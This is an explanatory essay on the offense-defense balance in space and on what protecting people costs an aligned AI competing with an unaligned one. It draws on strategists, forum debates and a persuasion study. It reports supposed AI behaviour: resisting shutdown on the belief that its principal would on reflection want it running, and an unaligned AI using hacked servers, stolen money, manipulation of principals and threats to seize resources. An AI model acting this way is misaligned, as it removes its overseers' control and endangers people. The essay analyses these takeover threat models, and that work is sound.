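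A commenter raised a different objection, that anything large in space is hard to defend. Tiny debris can destroy a satellite, and a huge, thin structure would be even more fragile. AI systems defending Earth could wreck it for much less than it cost to build, so Earth would have the advantage at first. The commenter expected Earth to lose that advantage later, because a civilization that surrounded the sun with solar collectors could use far more energy than one confined to Earth.

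The post's author tended to agree but thought the argument still held, since the attacker could build farther away. The distance would make the attacker harder to find and hit, but it would usually also slow the attacker's growth if it relied on solar power, because sunlight at Jupiter's distance is about 1/27 as strong as at Earth's.

The commenter's objection also assumes that the defenders would recognize the structure as a threat and shoot early. In its first years it might look like an ordinary solar power station or data center, perhaps with a legal owner on Earth. Institutions that were too cautious to expand into space might also hesitate to destroy the structure.

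## Attack and defense between settlements in space

An object in Earth orbit is easy to hit, but hitting one near another star is very hard. Strategists call a setting offense-dominant if attacking takes fewer resources than defending, and defense-dominant if the reverse is true. In space, the balance depends largely on distance, which delays both the attack and the information an attacker needs to aim it.

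### Satellites and space stations

Many strategists think that Earth orbit favors the attacker. A satellite follows a predictable path with no terrain to hide behind, and every kilogram of protection leaves less for the equipment its mission needs. It may take nearly ten years to design and then stay in use for 10 to 15 more, so the weapon sent against it is usually newer. In *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, Townsend (2020), a US Army officer, accepts these points for a single satellite but calls the wider belief in offense dominance a misperception.

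Armies use space mainly to gather and send information. If an enemy jams or destroys one satellite, an operator can often move the signal to another within moments. Townsend therefore thinks the balance between offense and defense depends on the target. It strongly favors offense against one satellite, is roughly neutral for a constellation, depending on its size, and slightly favors defense of a whole country's ability to keep using space. In 2020 he thought offense had a slight overall advantage, but he expected that to reverse as companies launched more satellites. The number of active satellites had already grown from about 500 in 2008 to more than 2,218 in December 2019.

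Mistaken beliefs about the balance between attack and defense can be dangerous because of the security dilemma, in which one country arms to feel safer and its neighbors feel less safe and arm too. Secrecy makes this worse. For example, Townsend describes a 2014 Russian launch after which a supposed piece of debris began to maneuver.

*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that attackers in space have an inherent advantage. The Prussian strategist Clausewitz considered defense the stronger form of war, and an article in The Space Review applies his reasoning to space. Kleitz answers that this reasoning depends on conditions on land, where a defender can hide, dig in and fight close to its supplies, and that space is too open and remote for this. Kleitz says a defender in space would need a "parallel offensive", an immediate counterattack that denies the attacker the initiative.

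Townsend and Kleitz are partly answering different questions. Townsend asks whether a service would survive an attack, and Kleitz asks who gains by acting first. For AI systems running on a large constellation, survival of the service is a good measure, because operators could restart a lost copy on another satellite with room for it. People in a space station are in the position of a single satellite. Other stations might survive, but neither that nor a counterattack would help the people on the station that was attacked.

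### Between planets

The researcher Anders Sandberg thinks that distance makes people safer. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, he points out that a missile fired at someone on Mars would take months to arrive, which gives the target time to move away. But in Earth orbit, everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are serious dangers.

A laser beam arrives much sooner than a missile, but it can't turn. The attacker sees the target by light that has already crossed the distance between them, and the beam then has to cross it again. The table shows how far the target would be from its expected position when the beam arrived if it had changed its speed by one meter per second as soon as that light left it.

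| Distance | Age of the attacker's information when the beam arrives | How far off the target would be |
|---|---|---|
| Ground to geostationary orbit | 0.24 seconds | 24 centimeters |
| Earth to Mars, on average | 25 minutes | 1.5 kilometers |
| The sun to the nearest star | 8.5 years | 270,000 kilometers |
| 50,000 light-years, within our galaxy | 100,000 years | 3.2 billion kilometers |
| Our galaxy to Andromeda | 5 million years | 160 billion kilometers |

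Months of warning would let a target dodge an unguided weapon only if the target could move. A town on Mars can't, and astronomers can predict the planet's position centuries ahead. The residents could escape in that time only if they had somewhere else to go with air and food. An aligned AI could use the same months to send its weights to other sites, which takes minutes once the sites exist. A guided missile could follow a moving target, though defenders would have months to find the missile and shoot at it.

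Sandberg expects war to be likely at some distances and unlikely at others. As people first spread out, fighting should become harder. Once they learn to travel well between stars, each solar system might become easy to reach, and he thinks several hostile groups would struggle to share one. Across a whole galaxy, conflict might become difficult again because it would take so long to set up. He calls all this very unclear, since it depends partly on physics.

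### A war between galaxies

The most detailed analysis is a November 2025 essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge about a war between our galaxy and Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Wiblin, who also conducted the Sandberg interview, has retold it. Each side uses the energy of every star in its galaxy, making it a Kardashev III civilization, and has nothing useful left to invent. Millidge assumes that nothing can travel faster than light and considers three kinds of weapon.

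The first is a great many lasers around different stars, all aimed at one point. The defenders would have no warning, because nothing travels faster than the beam. But by the time the beam arrived, the attacker's aiming information would be five million years old. Stars and planets move predictably enough to be hit after that long, but a habitat that occasionally changed course could be almost anywhere. Spreading the beam to cover more space would weaken it.

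The second weapon is a solid object moving at, say, 90% of the speed of light. It needs no explosive because the collision releases so much energy. It can carry sensors and small engines to find targets and steer toward them as it approaches. But it is slower than light, so the defenders could have warning. An object launched from Andromeda at that speed would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defenders could deflect it instead of destroying it. If they heated one side with a laser, the escaping vapor would push it sideways, and it would probably miss.

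Invasion ships have to slow down on arrival, either by burning fuel carried from home or by dragging on the thin gas between the stars. Either method would make them visible for thousands of years. They would then face defenders with all their factories nearby, while their own supplies were millions of years away. Millidge thinks an invader would do better to land small self-replicating machines in parts of the galaxy where bombardment had already destroyed the defenses.

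A careful defender would therefore avoid living around stars. It would take hydrogen from stars for fuel and spread its population over billions of habitats that changed course at random. It would also need backup factories, telescopes far outside the galaxy, and the ability to strike back. Millidge compares attacking such a civilization to trying "to punch holes in a fog". He concludes that the attacker would use more resources than it could gain, in a war lasting millions or perhaps billions of years.

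### Checking the physics

Several of the essay's figures are wrong. Millidge puts the combined laser's power at 10³⁵ watts and the energy needed to blow the Earth apart at 10³² joules, and concludes that the laser would take ten microseconds to do it. Dividing the energy by the power gives a thousandth of a second, which is a hundred times longer. Wiblin repeats the mistake as "a few microseconds". Destroying the Earth in ten microseconds would take about 10³⁷ watts, roughly the output of all the stars in our galaxy.

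An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, identifies a more important error. Light leaving an opening always spreads, making a spot with a radius of about 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of the opening. Millidge suggests openings thousands of kilometers wide and a target area a few hundred kilometers in radius. With visible light, an opening 1,000 kilometers wide would make a spot about 14 million kilometers in radius at Andromeda's distance. To make a spot 100 kilometers in radius, the opening would have to be about 140 million kilometers wide, nearly the distance from the Earth to the sun. The width given in the critique is hundreds to thousands of times larger than the result of its own formula.

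The Earth would be destroyed even with this correction. If the beam were 14 million kilometers in radius, the planet would still intercept about 2 × 10²⁸ watts, more than 100 billion times the power it receives from the sun, and would break apart within hours.

Dispersed habitats would still be fairly safe. Settlers in space would probably want about ten tonnes of shielding per square meter against radiation, and vaporizing that would take roughly 10¹¹ joules. The disk of our galaxy covers about 7 × 10⁴¹ square meters, so an attacker who couldn't find the habitats and fired at the whole disk would need about 7 × 10⁵² joules. Delivering that energy at 10³⁵ watts would take more than 20 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. Even with the output of every star in its galaxy, the attacker would need about 200 million years.

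Another objection in the critique is that the beam could be brighter behind a black hole, one of Millidge's shelters, than elsewhere, because gravity bends passing light inward.

Some of the critique's other objections are weak. It describes fast projectiles as braking before impact, though in Millidge's account only the invasion ships brake. According to the critique, deflecting a million-tonne projectile would also take a lot of energy, about 10²⁰ joules. But at 90% of the speed of light that projectile carries about 10²⁶ joules, so the defender would use about a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

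Millidge and the critique both overestimate how much time a late warning leaves defenders. The critique gives them 4,000 seconds to deal with a projectile first seen one light-hour away. The projectile takes that long to arrive, but its light takes 3,600 seconds to reach the defenders, so they would have only 400 seconds to respond. Their own beam would also need part of that time to reach the projectile. The sideways push would have to be about 20 times stronger than the critique assumes, but it would still take far fewer resources than the attack. If the projectile traveled at 99% of the speed of light, the warning would shrink to 36 seconds. Sensors placed light-years away would help much more than stronger lasers.

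Planets are also harder to defend than habitats because they are larger targets. In the critique's example, the projectile moves 100 kilometers off course, enough to miss a habitat. A projectile heading for the Earth's center would have to move more than 6,000 kilometers to miss the planet.

### Surprise, youth and hatred

Millidge's conclusion applies to two equally advanced civilizations that have both prepared for war. He allows for exceptions. A surprise attack could cripple a defender that had grown careless and gathered its population around stars. A young civilization might take few resources to destroy before it had spread out. And an attacker that hated its neighbor might not care that the war used more resources than it gained.

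Wiblin points out that the Earth, Mars and any power stations built around the sun would all be on predictable paths. He takes some comfort in the fact that nobody has destroyed the Earth, even though its life has been visible from afar for hundreds of millions of years. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if someone had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to notice. Wiblin thinks people could almost certainly put backup settlements on random orbits around the sun within 1,000 years.

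The advantage of defense over long distances would also protect an unaligned AI. Millidge reasons that an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by using up its own galaxy than by invading a neighboring one. So it would probably leave distant people alone, but they would lack the resources to remove it. Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. People and an unaligned AI would then compete mostly before either had left the solar system, at the distances where attacking is easiest.

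Millidge thinks attack and defense are much more evenly matched within one galaxy, because information about a neighboring star is only years old. He leaves out hacking, persuasion and diplomacy. He expects advanced software to be hard to break into, partly because encrypting a message is far easier than cracking it.

### Disasters that spread by themselves

Weapons that must be aimed might do little against settlements scattered across a galaxy, but self-replicating machines would not need aiming. They are one of several dangers behind the argument, mentioned earlier, that settling other stars would probably doom humanity in the long run. Another is strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might turn ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. A third is vacuum decay. If empty space isn't in its most stable state, a sufficiently violent event might create a bubble of a more stable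 state, which would expand at nearly the speed of light, changing the laws of physics inside it and destroying everything made of atoms.

The danger grows with the number of settlements and accumulates over time. Toby Ord has noted that a galaxy with 100 billion settled star systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. If 100 million systems each had a 1 in 10 billion chance per century of starting such a disaster, the chance for the whole galaxy would be about 1% per century and 63% over 10,000 years. Settling a few more worlds would make people safer from local disasters, such as asteroid impacts, but settling millions more could make them less safe.

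One critic thought humanity would probably survive these dangers, partly because people who could predict them would deal with them beforehand. Interstellar travel is slow and difficult, so very capable aligned AI would probably be developed first and have time to find solutions, such as sending AI monitors with every ship. The critic also expected advanced settlements to watch for hostile self-replicating machines and destroy them before they became too strong.

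The same critic questioned whether anyone could cause vacuum decay even if physics allowed it. Similarly, the theory of gravity allows a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter. Cosmic rays have been colliding for billions of years at energies far above those in any particle accelerator, apparently without setting off vacuum decay. Sandberg adds that even vacuum decay would spare distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe carries them away too fast for the bubble of decay to reach them.

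The argument's author replied that the first ship might leave before superintelligent AI existed. Faster ships could catch up with it later, but the settlers might not want an AI to govern them.

In a 2026 follow-up, the same author estimated a 20% to 70% chance, "depending on the day", that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilization. The author had earlier thought attackers would always win eventually, but now expected physics to favor defenders. Self-replicating machines might be easy to stop unless someone released them in an empty region where they could multiply undisturbed.

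The follow-up proposes removing one of three conditions that make a disaster likely: settlements being powerful, numerous and different from one another. An enforcer could limit the resources each settlement controls, though it would need to be stronger than all of them and might abuse its power. People could send machines to gather energy instead of founding settlements themselves. Or they could live in virtual worlds and be unable to affect anything outside them.

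Settlements run by software would be easier to make alike than settlements of people. If every star system ran the same AI, all of them would probably behave the same way, so the chance of disaster would be close to zero or one. That would remove the risk from one rogue settlement among millions, but a single shared flaw could ruin them all. People differ in ways that nobody can fully control, which makes it hard to guarantee that none of them would cause a catastrophe.

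Human fragility matters much less in these cases than in a plague. Vacuum decay and strange matter would destroy computers as thoroughly as bodies, so an AI that wanted to survive would have as much reason as people to prevent them. Self-replicating machines might leave their maker's computers intact, but only if the maker kept control of the machines.

### Whether settlements would fight

These dangers would be greater if settlements were hostile to one another. Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, concludes that spreading through the universe could make human extinction more likely. Torres draws on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common ruler would live in constant fear of one another. Torres expects settlers on different worlds to become distinct species with their own cultures, politics and religions, and to be at war or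 afraid of it. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes Torres as calling every second of delay in settling space "immensely desirable".

In his reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Cirkovic (2018) first argues that human aggression comes from natural selection, so descendants who had left biology behind would probably be more peaceful. This is the weakest part of his reply, because two AI systems with no anger or tribal loyalty could still want the same star for incompatible purposes. Cirkovic accepts that goals could differ, but says that conflict need not lead to violence and that those who expect war must show why it would.

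Cirkovic's physical arguments are stronger. Torres imagined weapons that could destroy whole galaxies, but Cirkovic calculates that pulling our galaxy's stars apart would take at least 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, more than 3,000 suns would release if converted entirely into energy. Millidge's laser would need about 190 million years to deliver that much. But an attacker could kill everyone in a galaxy without moving its stars, so the calculation doesn't cover self-replicating machines.

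Cirkovic also doubts that war between stars could be worthwhile. Defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in supplies and knowledge of their own system, and they could destroy whatever the attacker had come for. Billions of undefended stars would be available elsewhere. Groups that wanted to spread an ideology could send messages, which would take far fewer resources than sending soldiers.

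He also objects that Torres treats all distances alike. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system and years between nearby stars, which he compares to the delays in ancient empires. Settlements would become as isolated as Torres expects only across much larger distances, so Torres's argument gives little reason not to settle Mars. People could also become just as diverse on Earth, where enemies would be much easier to reach.

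Even if defense took far fewer resources than attack, settlements might still fear each other. Townsend, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, explains that a security dilemma can remain when defense has the advantage if nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. In Millidge's war, the same lasers could deflect a projectile, carry power between stars or burn a neighbor's planet. People living on a planet would have more reason to fear such lasers than dispersed machines would.

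### Warm habitats and cold machines

Dispersal is physically possible for people, but harder than for AI systems. A habitat for 10,000 people with 100 square meters of hull per person would need about ten million tonnes of shielding. Changing its speed by one meter per second would use about 330 tonnes of propellant, assuming an exhaust speed of 30 kilometers per second. Settlers could spare that much propellant every few thousand years, which is often enough to make an attacker in another galaxy miss, but they would have to give up living on planets.

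A habitat full of people also can't hide easily, because it has to stay warm. Growing food under lamps would take more than 5 kilowatts per person, so a habitat of 10,000 people would release over 50 megawatts of heat and could never stop. A working data center of the same power would be just as visible. But an AI could leave copies of its weights on drives in unpowered vessels, which would gradually become almost as cold as the space around them. It would also need machines that could restart after thousands of years and rebuild, which nobody has made.

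Spreading out would create a different problem for AI systems. Millidge points out that a very large mind works quickly only if its parts are close together, because signals between them can't travel faster than light. If its chips were a light-second apart, every exchange between them would take at least two seconds. So the most capable AI might have to stay in one dense, hot and valuable place, or accept much slower thought. People living light-years apart would each think as fast as they do now, because a human mind fits inside a skull.

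## What protecting people costs an aligned AI

A conflict with an unaligned AI would probably begin while nearly everyone still lives on Earth, so an aligned AI would have to keep the people it serves alive while it competed. This would give it more to do than an equally capable unaligned AI. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, Lukas Finnveden observed that besides flexible influence, people want to stay alive and to stay in touch with the rest of the world without going insane.

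Providing people with food, shelter and clean air takes resources that an unaligned AI could use to grow. People are also hard to move. A model's weights can reach another site in minutes, but evacuating a city of a million people in 50-seat buses takes 20,000 trips, and the passengers need somewhere to live when they arrive.

An aligned AI would also have to avoid tactics that harm its own side. An unaligned AI could cover farmland with solar panels, for example, but an aligned one would have to leave enough land for crops. Wei Dai suggested that an unaligned AI might choose methods that people find abhorrent, such as running programs that suffer, so that an aligned AI couldn't copy it. Christiano wasn't sure this was possible.

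The larger side may also have to spend its resources on things that benefit both sides. Finnveden pointed out that small groups have less reason to help prevent a shared catastrophe, though they benefit from prevention as much as anyone. An AI with 1% of the world's resources could leave it to those who hold the other 99% to prevent a nuclear war.

### Two growth models

The long-run cost of protecting people depends mainly on whether it grows with the defenders' wealth. Suppose defenders hold 99 units of resources, attackers hold 1, and anyone who reinvests everything doubles their holdings each year. The attackers have nobody to protect, so they reinvest everything.

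In the first model, protection always takes 10% of what the defenders would otherwise reinvest. Their growth rate falls by a tenth, so their holdings double about every 13 months instead of every 12. After *t* years they have 99 × 2^(0.9*t*) units and the attackers have 2^*t*. The two sides are level when 2^(0.1*t*) = 99, which happens after about 66 years. (This assumes that growth compounds continuously. If the defenders paid once at the end of each year, it would take about 90 years.)

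In the second model, protecting people takes a fixed 9.9 units each year, which is 10% of the 99 units the defenders gain in the first year. The defenders could cover this forever by setting aside 9.9 units at the start, because this fund would double every year and they could use the gain for protection. Their other 89.1 units would double every year, as the attackers' holdings do.

| Years | Defenders' units for each attacker unit, if protection takes 10% of reinvestment | The same, if protection costs a fixed sum |
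|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 49.5 | 89.1 |
| 20 | 24.8 | 89.1 |
| 40 | 6.2 | 89.1 |
| 66 | 1.0 | 89.1 |

If protecting people takes a fixed sum, the defenders lose 10% of their resources once, and their share of all resources falls from 99% to 98.9%. If it takes a constant percentage, their lead halves every ten years.

Growth in the first model might hit a physical limit before the model reaches its end. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, and the sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much. If the model's units measured energy, the two sides would be using all the sun's output after about 49 years. The defenders would still have more than three times as much as the attackers at that point, but a rival with nearly a quarter of all resources would be far more dangerous than one with 1%.

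### Which model fits food, shelter and air

Food fits the second model well, because people don't need more calories as they get richer. A year's grain for one person costs about $115, so feeding 8.2 billion people costs roughly $940 billion a year, less than 1% of the world's output. If output doubled every year, the same $940 billion would be less than a thousandth of 1% of output after ten years. Even if the population grew by 2% a year, the fund in the second model would have to be only about 2% larger.

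Shelter and clean air are similar. A room needs about the same filter in a rich society as in a poor one, and much of the cost comes from equipping the buildings at the start.

But people usually want more than survival. Households and governments now consume about three-quarters of the world's output, and people tend to expect more from life as their income rises. If an aligned AI's principals insisted on spending a constant share of their growing wealth on themselves, the first model would apply, even though keeping them alive would cost very little.

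The second model also depends on fast growth. Paying a fixed sum each year amounts to a one-time loss of that sum divided by the yearly growth rate. If protection costs 1% of the defenders' initial holdings each year and holdings double every year, the loss is 1%. If holdings grow by only 3% a year, as the world economy roughly does today, the loss is a third. At that growth rate, protection costing 3% a year would stop the defenders' holdings from growing at all. So protection would be hardest to afford before AI had sped up growth.

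Defense against an active enemy may be closer to the first model, because the resources it requires can rise with the enemy's strength. If stopping an attack takes ten times the resources of launching it, attackers with one unit could force the defenders to use ten of their 99. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. It also warns that defensive tools can help attackers, since either side can use a program that finds software flaws.

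Attackers who spend their resources on weapons aren't reinvesting them, though, so they can't also double their holdings every year. The defenders are worse off if attackers keep growing but could switch to weapons without anyone noticing. The defenders would then have to prepare for an attack that might never come, and prepare more each year.

### When people prefer the present

Christiano considered a related cost, that people care about the present as well as the distant future. As a simple approximation, he suggested counting only people's preferences about the long term. An unaligned AI that cared more about the long term might then gain a one-time advantage, but he thought the basic dynamics would stay the same. This fits the second model. If people spent half of their 99 units on themselves and reinvested the rest, they would still hold 98% of the remaining resources.

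Wei Dai called this "too glib". If people would decide, on reflection, that they should have given much more weight to the long term, even a one-time advantage for unaligned AI could lose them much of the universe's potential value. The loss would depend on how many resources they used and how far ahead they were. Defenders who used 99% of their 99 units would have about as much left as the attackers. If the two sides started at 60 to 40, using half would leave the defenders with 30 units to the attackers' 40.

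Wei Dai also thought the loss might happen more than once, because people's values may not be consistent over time. Suppose people divert a tenth of their reinvestment to their own enjoyment this year and plan to stop next year. When next year comes, they divert a tenth again and plan to stop the year after. Each decision looks like a one-time loss, but together they fit the first model.

Christiano shared the worry that people would neglect the long-term future. He was particularly concerned that they would mistakenly hand resources to an unaligned AI, which is worse than simply not competing. If defenders start with 99 units to the attackers' 1 and waste 10, they still lead 89 to 1, but if they give those 10 to the attackers, their lead shrinks to 89 to 11.

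### Decisions that wait for people

An AI that asks its principals before acting is slower than one that doesn't. If a plan has 100 steps that must happen in order, and a person needs ten minutes to approve each one, the approvals alone take almost 17 hours, plus any time the AI waits while the person sleeps.

People could speed this up by requiring approval for fewer actions, but it's unclear how much they would still need to understand. Wei Dai argued that an AI limited to actions people can understand can't match a strategy they can't understand. Christiano had broader instructions in mind, such as "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" of the company and its profits. Other AI systems could also help people judge an AI's proposals.

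These solutions require people to give up some direct control. Christiano wants an AI to do what its user would prefer after careful thought, which may differ from what the user says at the time. Wei Dai pointed out that such an AI might resist a person trying to switch it off if it believed that the person would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano replied that people might want to build the AI to always obey a shutdown order, for safety. An enemy could then defeat the AI by getting someone to give that order.

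The law imposes further delays. Otto and SammyDMartin describe five legal forms that a defensive AI could take, each with limits:

- A private security company can protect its clients' systems but has few powers outside them.
- A police force can act only after someone has broken a law, and only on its own territory.
- An army can act abroad, but other countries might treat this as an act of war.
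- A security service can act in secret, but discovery could escalate a conflict.
- An AI that has taken over the functions of a state, or closely advises its leader, can do whatever the constitution allows.

An unaligned AI could spread to hacked servers and use stolen money to pay people to work for it. It might also win power by manipulating people without breaking any law, in which case the police would have no grounds to intervene. A defensive AI would have legal advantages, such as access to money and staff, public trust and cooperation with the authorities. Otto and SammyDMartin conclude that nobody can yet tell which side would have the overall advantage.

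Seth Herd, commenting on the post by Otto and SammyDMartin, recommended Steven Byrnes's 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad human-level abilities). Herd valued its detailed treatment of nuclear weapons, which he considers the biggest risk. An AI that could start a nuclear war wouldn't need to build its own weapons, so protecting people also means guarding the weapons governments already have.

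Herd thought the defenses in Otto and SammyDMartin's post might work against human-level AI but not against an AI that could invent and plan at a truly superhuman level, so they would provide months or years of safety. He thought long-term safety would likely require either governments to stop such AI from spreading or someone with good intentions to take control of the world first. Otto answered that experts disagree about how powerful AI will become and how it might attack, so people should plan both for a world where attackers win and for one where defenders do.

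Both of Herd's strategies would reduce the number of dangerous rivals an aligned AI had to face. But under a single ruler, people would have only one AI, or one group of people, to trust. Buterin opposes a single dominant AI for this reason.

### Persuasion as fragility

An attacker might defeat an obedient aligned AI without hurting anyone, by persuading a principal to order it to stand down or give its resources away. How easily people change their minds is therefore a kind of fragility that researchers can measure.

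AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes an earlier study in *Science* that tested how well 19 AI models could change people's minds on more than 700 political issues. More than 76,000 people took part. It remained unclear whether AI could beat skilled human persuaders with a strong incentive to win.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, from AISI and the University of Oxford, reported four experiments on that question in June 2026 and added a follow-up in November. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The first three experiments worked as follows.

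1. A participant rated a position on British policy on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the ratings.
2. Software matched the participant at random with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.
3. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes, with six turns.
4. The participant rated the position again.

The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round persuasion contest, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters chose their own issues, researched them beforehand, practiced with real participants and could win £1,000 bonuses. AI was still more persuasive. In the first two experiments, it moved people's attitudes an average of 13.9 points more than a neutral conversation did.

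| Persuader | Average words per message | Average wait for a reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | — |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points less |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points less |
| AI limited to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points less |

The coaching tool let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at important moments. They still fell short of that AI, but they matched the AI that had to write at human speed. The researchers think the unrestricted AI won by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted AI, and the number of claims was closely correlated with how far people's attitudes moved.

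Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the other side had lied. In a conflict, an attacker could therefore fill a conversation with falsehoods and probably lose little persuasiveness.

Attitudes are easier to change than behavior, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

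When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on people from the first three experiments had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 over 5 to 10 months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The fourth experiment's effect on donations was also no longer detectable. This decay would help people in an election held months after a campaign, but it would help much less against an attacker who needed only one order, because a principal who gave away a company or shut down a defense system in a weak moment might be unable to undo it.

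The results don't show that an AI could talk people into surrender. A donation of less than £1 is a small decision, and the participants were paid online volunteers talking to strangers. People might trust a friend or colleague over any AI, and they would probably resist more strongly if their own lives were at stake. An attacker would also have to reach them through communication systems that check users' identities.

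The study didn't test people who had an aligned AI as an adviser. Such an adviser could check claims, point out missing facts and limit how fast messages arrived. Limiting speed alone would help only partly, since the restricted AI was still about 70% as persuasive as the unrestricted one. An adviser as capable as the attacker should also be able to predict how a message would affect its reader.

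Predicting that a message will change someone's mind isn't always enough to justify blocking it, because good arguments change minds too. An adviser can often check a factual claim, but people have no agreed way to settle many moral questions. An adviser that blocked every message likely to change a person's values would also block honest criticism. If one message in 1,000 is manipulative, and the adviser catches 99% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the others, it will block about ten honest messages for every manipulative one. The person would also come to depend on the adviser for nearly everything they knew, so a flaw in it could mislead them as thoroughly as an enemy could.

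Like people, AI systems can be manipulated with words, and a jailbreak that works on one copy of a model tends to work on the others. No single message would manipulate everyone, but developers can't fix people's weaknesses with an update. An attacker can target either an aligned AI or the people it works with, so both need protection. An unaligned AI working without people only has to protect itself.

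### Threatening the attacker's hardware

Defenders could respond to a threat against people by threatening the computers an attacking AI needs to run. But an attacker with few resources has little to lose. Suppose an AI holds 1% of the world's resources and expects to end up with all of them if its attack succeeds and none if retaliation destroys it. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it does better on average by attacking unless retaliation has at least a 99% chance of succeeding.

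Defenders could hardly be that sure. If the attacker had five sites and the defenders had an independent 95% chance of finding and destroying each one, they would get all five only about 77% of the time. Destroying four might be enough if the last site couldn't rebuild the rest. The best targets would therefore be the chip factories and power plants that the attacker needs to recover, but the defenders' own AI and people might need them too.

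An attack that killed everyone would also leave no one to order retaliation. People could tell an aligned AI in advance to retaliate without them, but it might then start a war by mistake. If such a system had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 5%.

Some attackers would have nothing to protect. Wei Dai noted that some people want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, and could build an AI with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

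An AI that does want resources might agree to peace in return for a larger share. If the defenders let it hold 10% instead of 1%, a 90% chance of successful retaliation would be enough to deter it. But the AI would then have used a threat to increase its share tenfold, and it could reinvest the gains.
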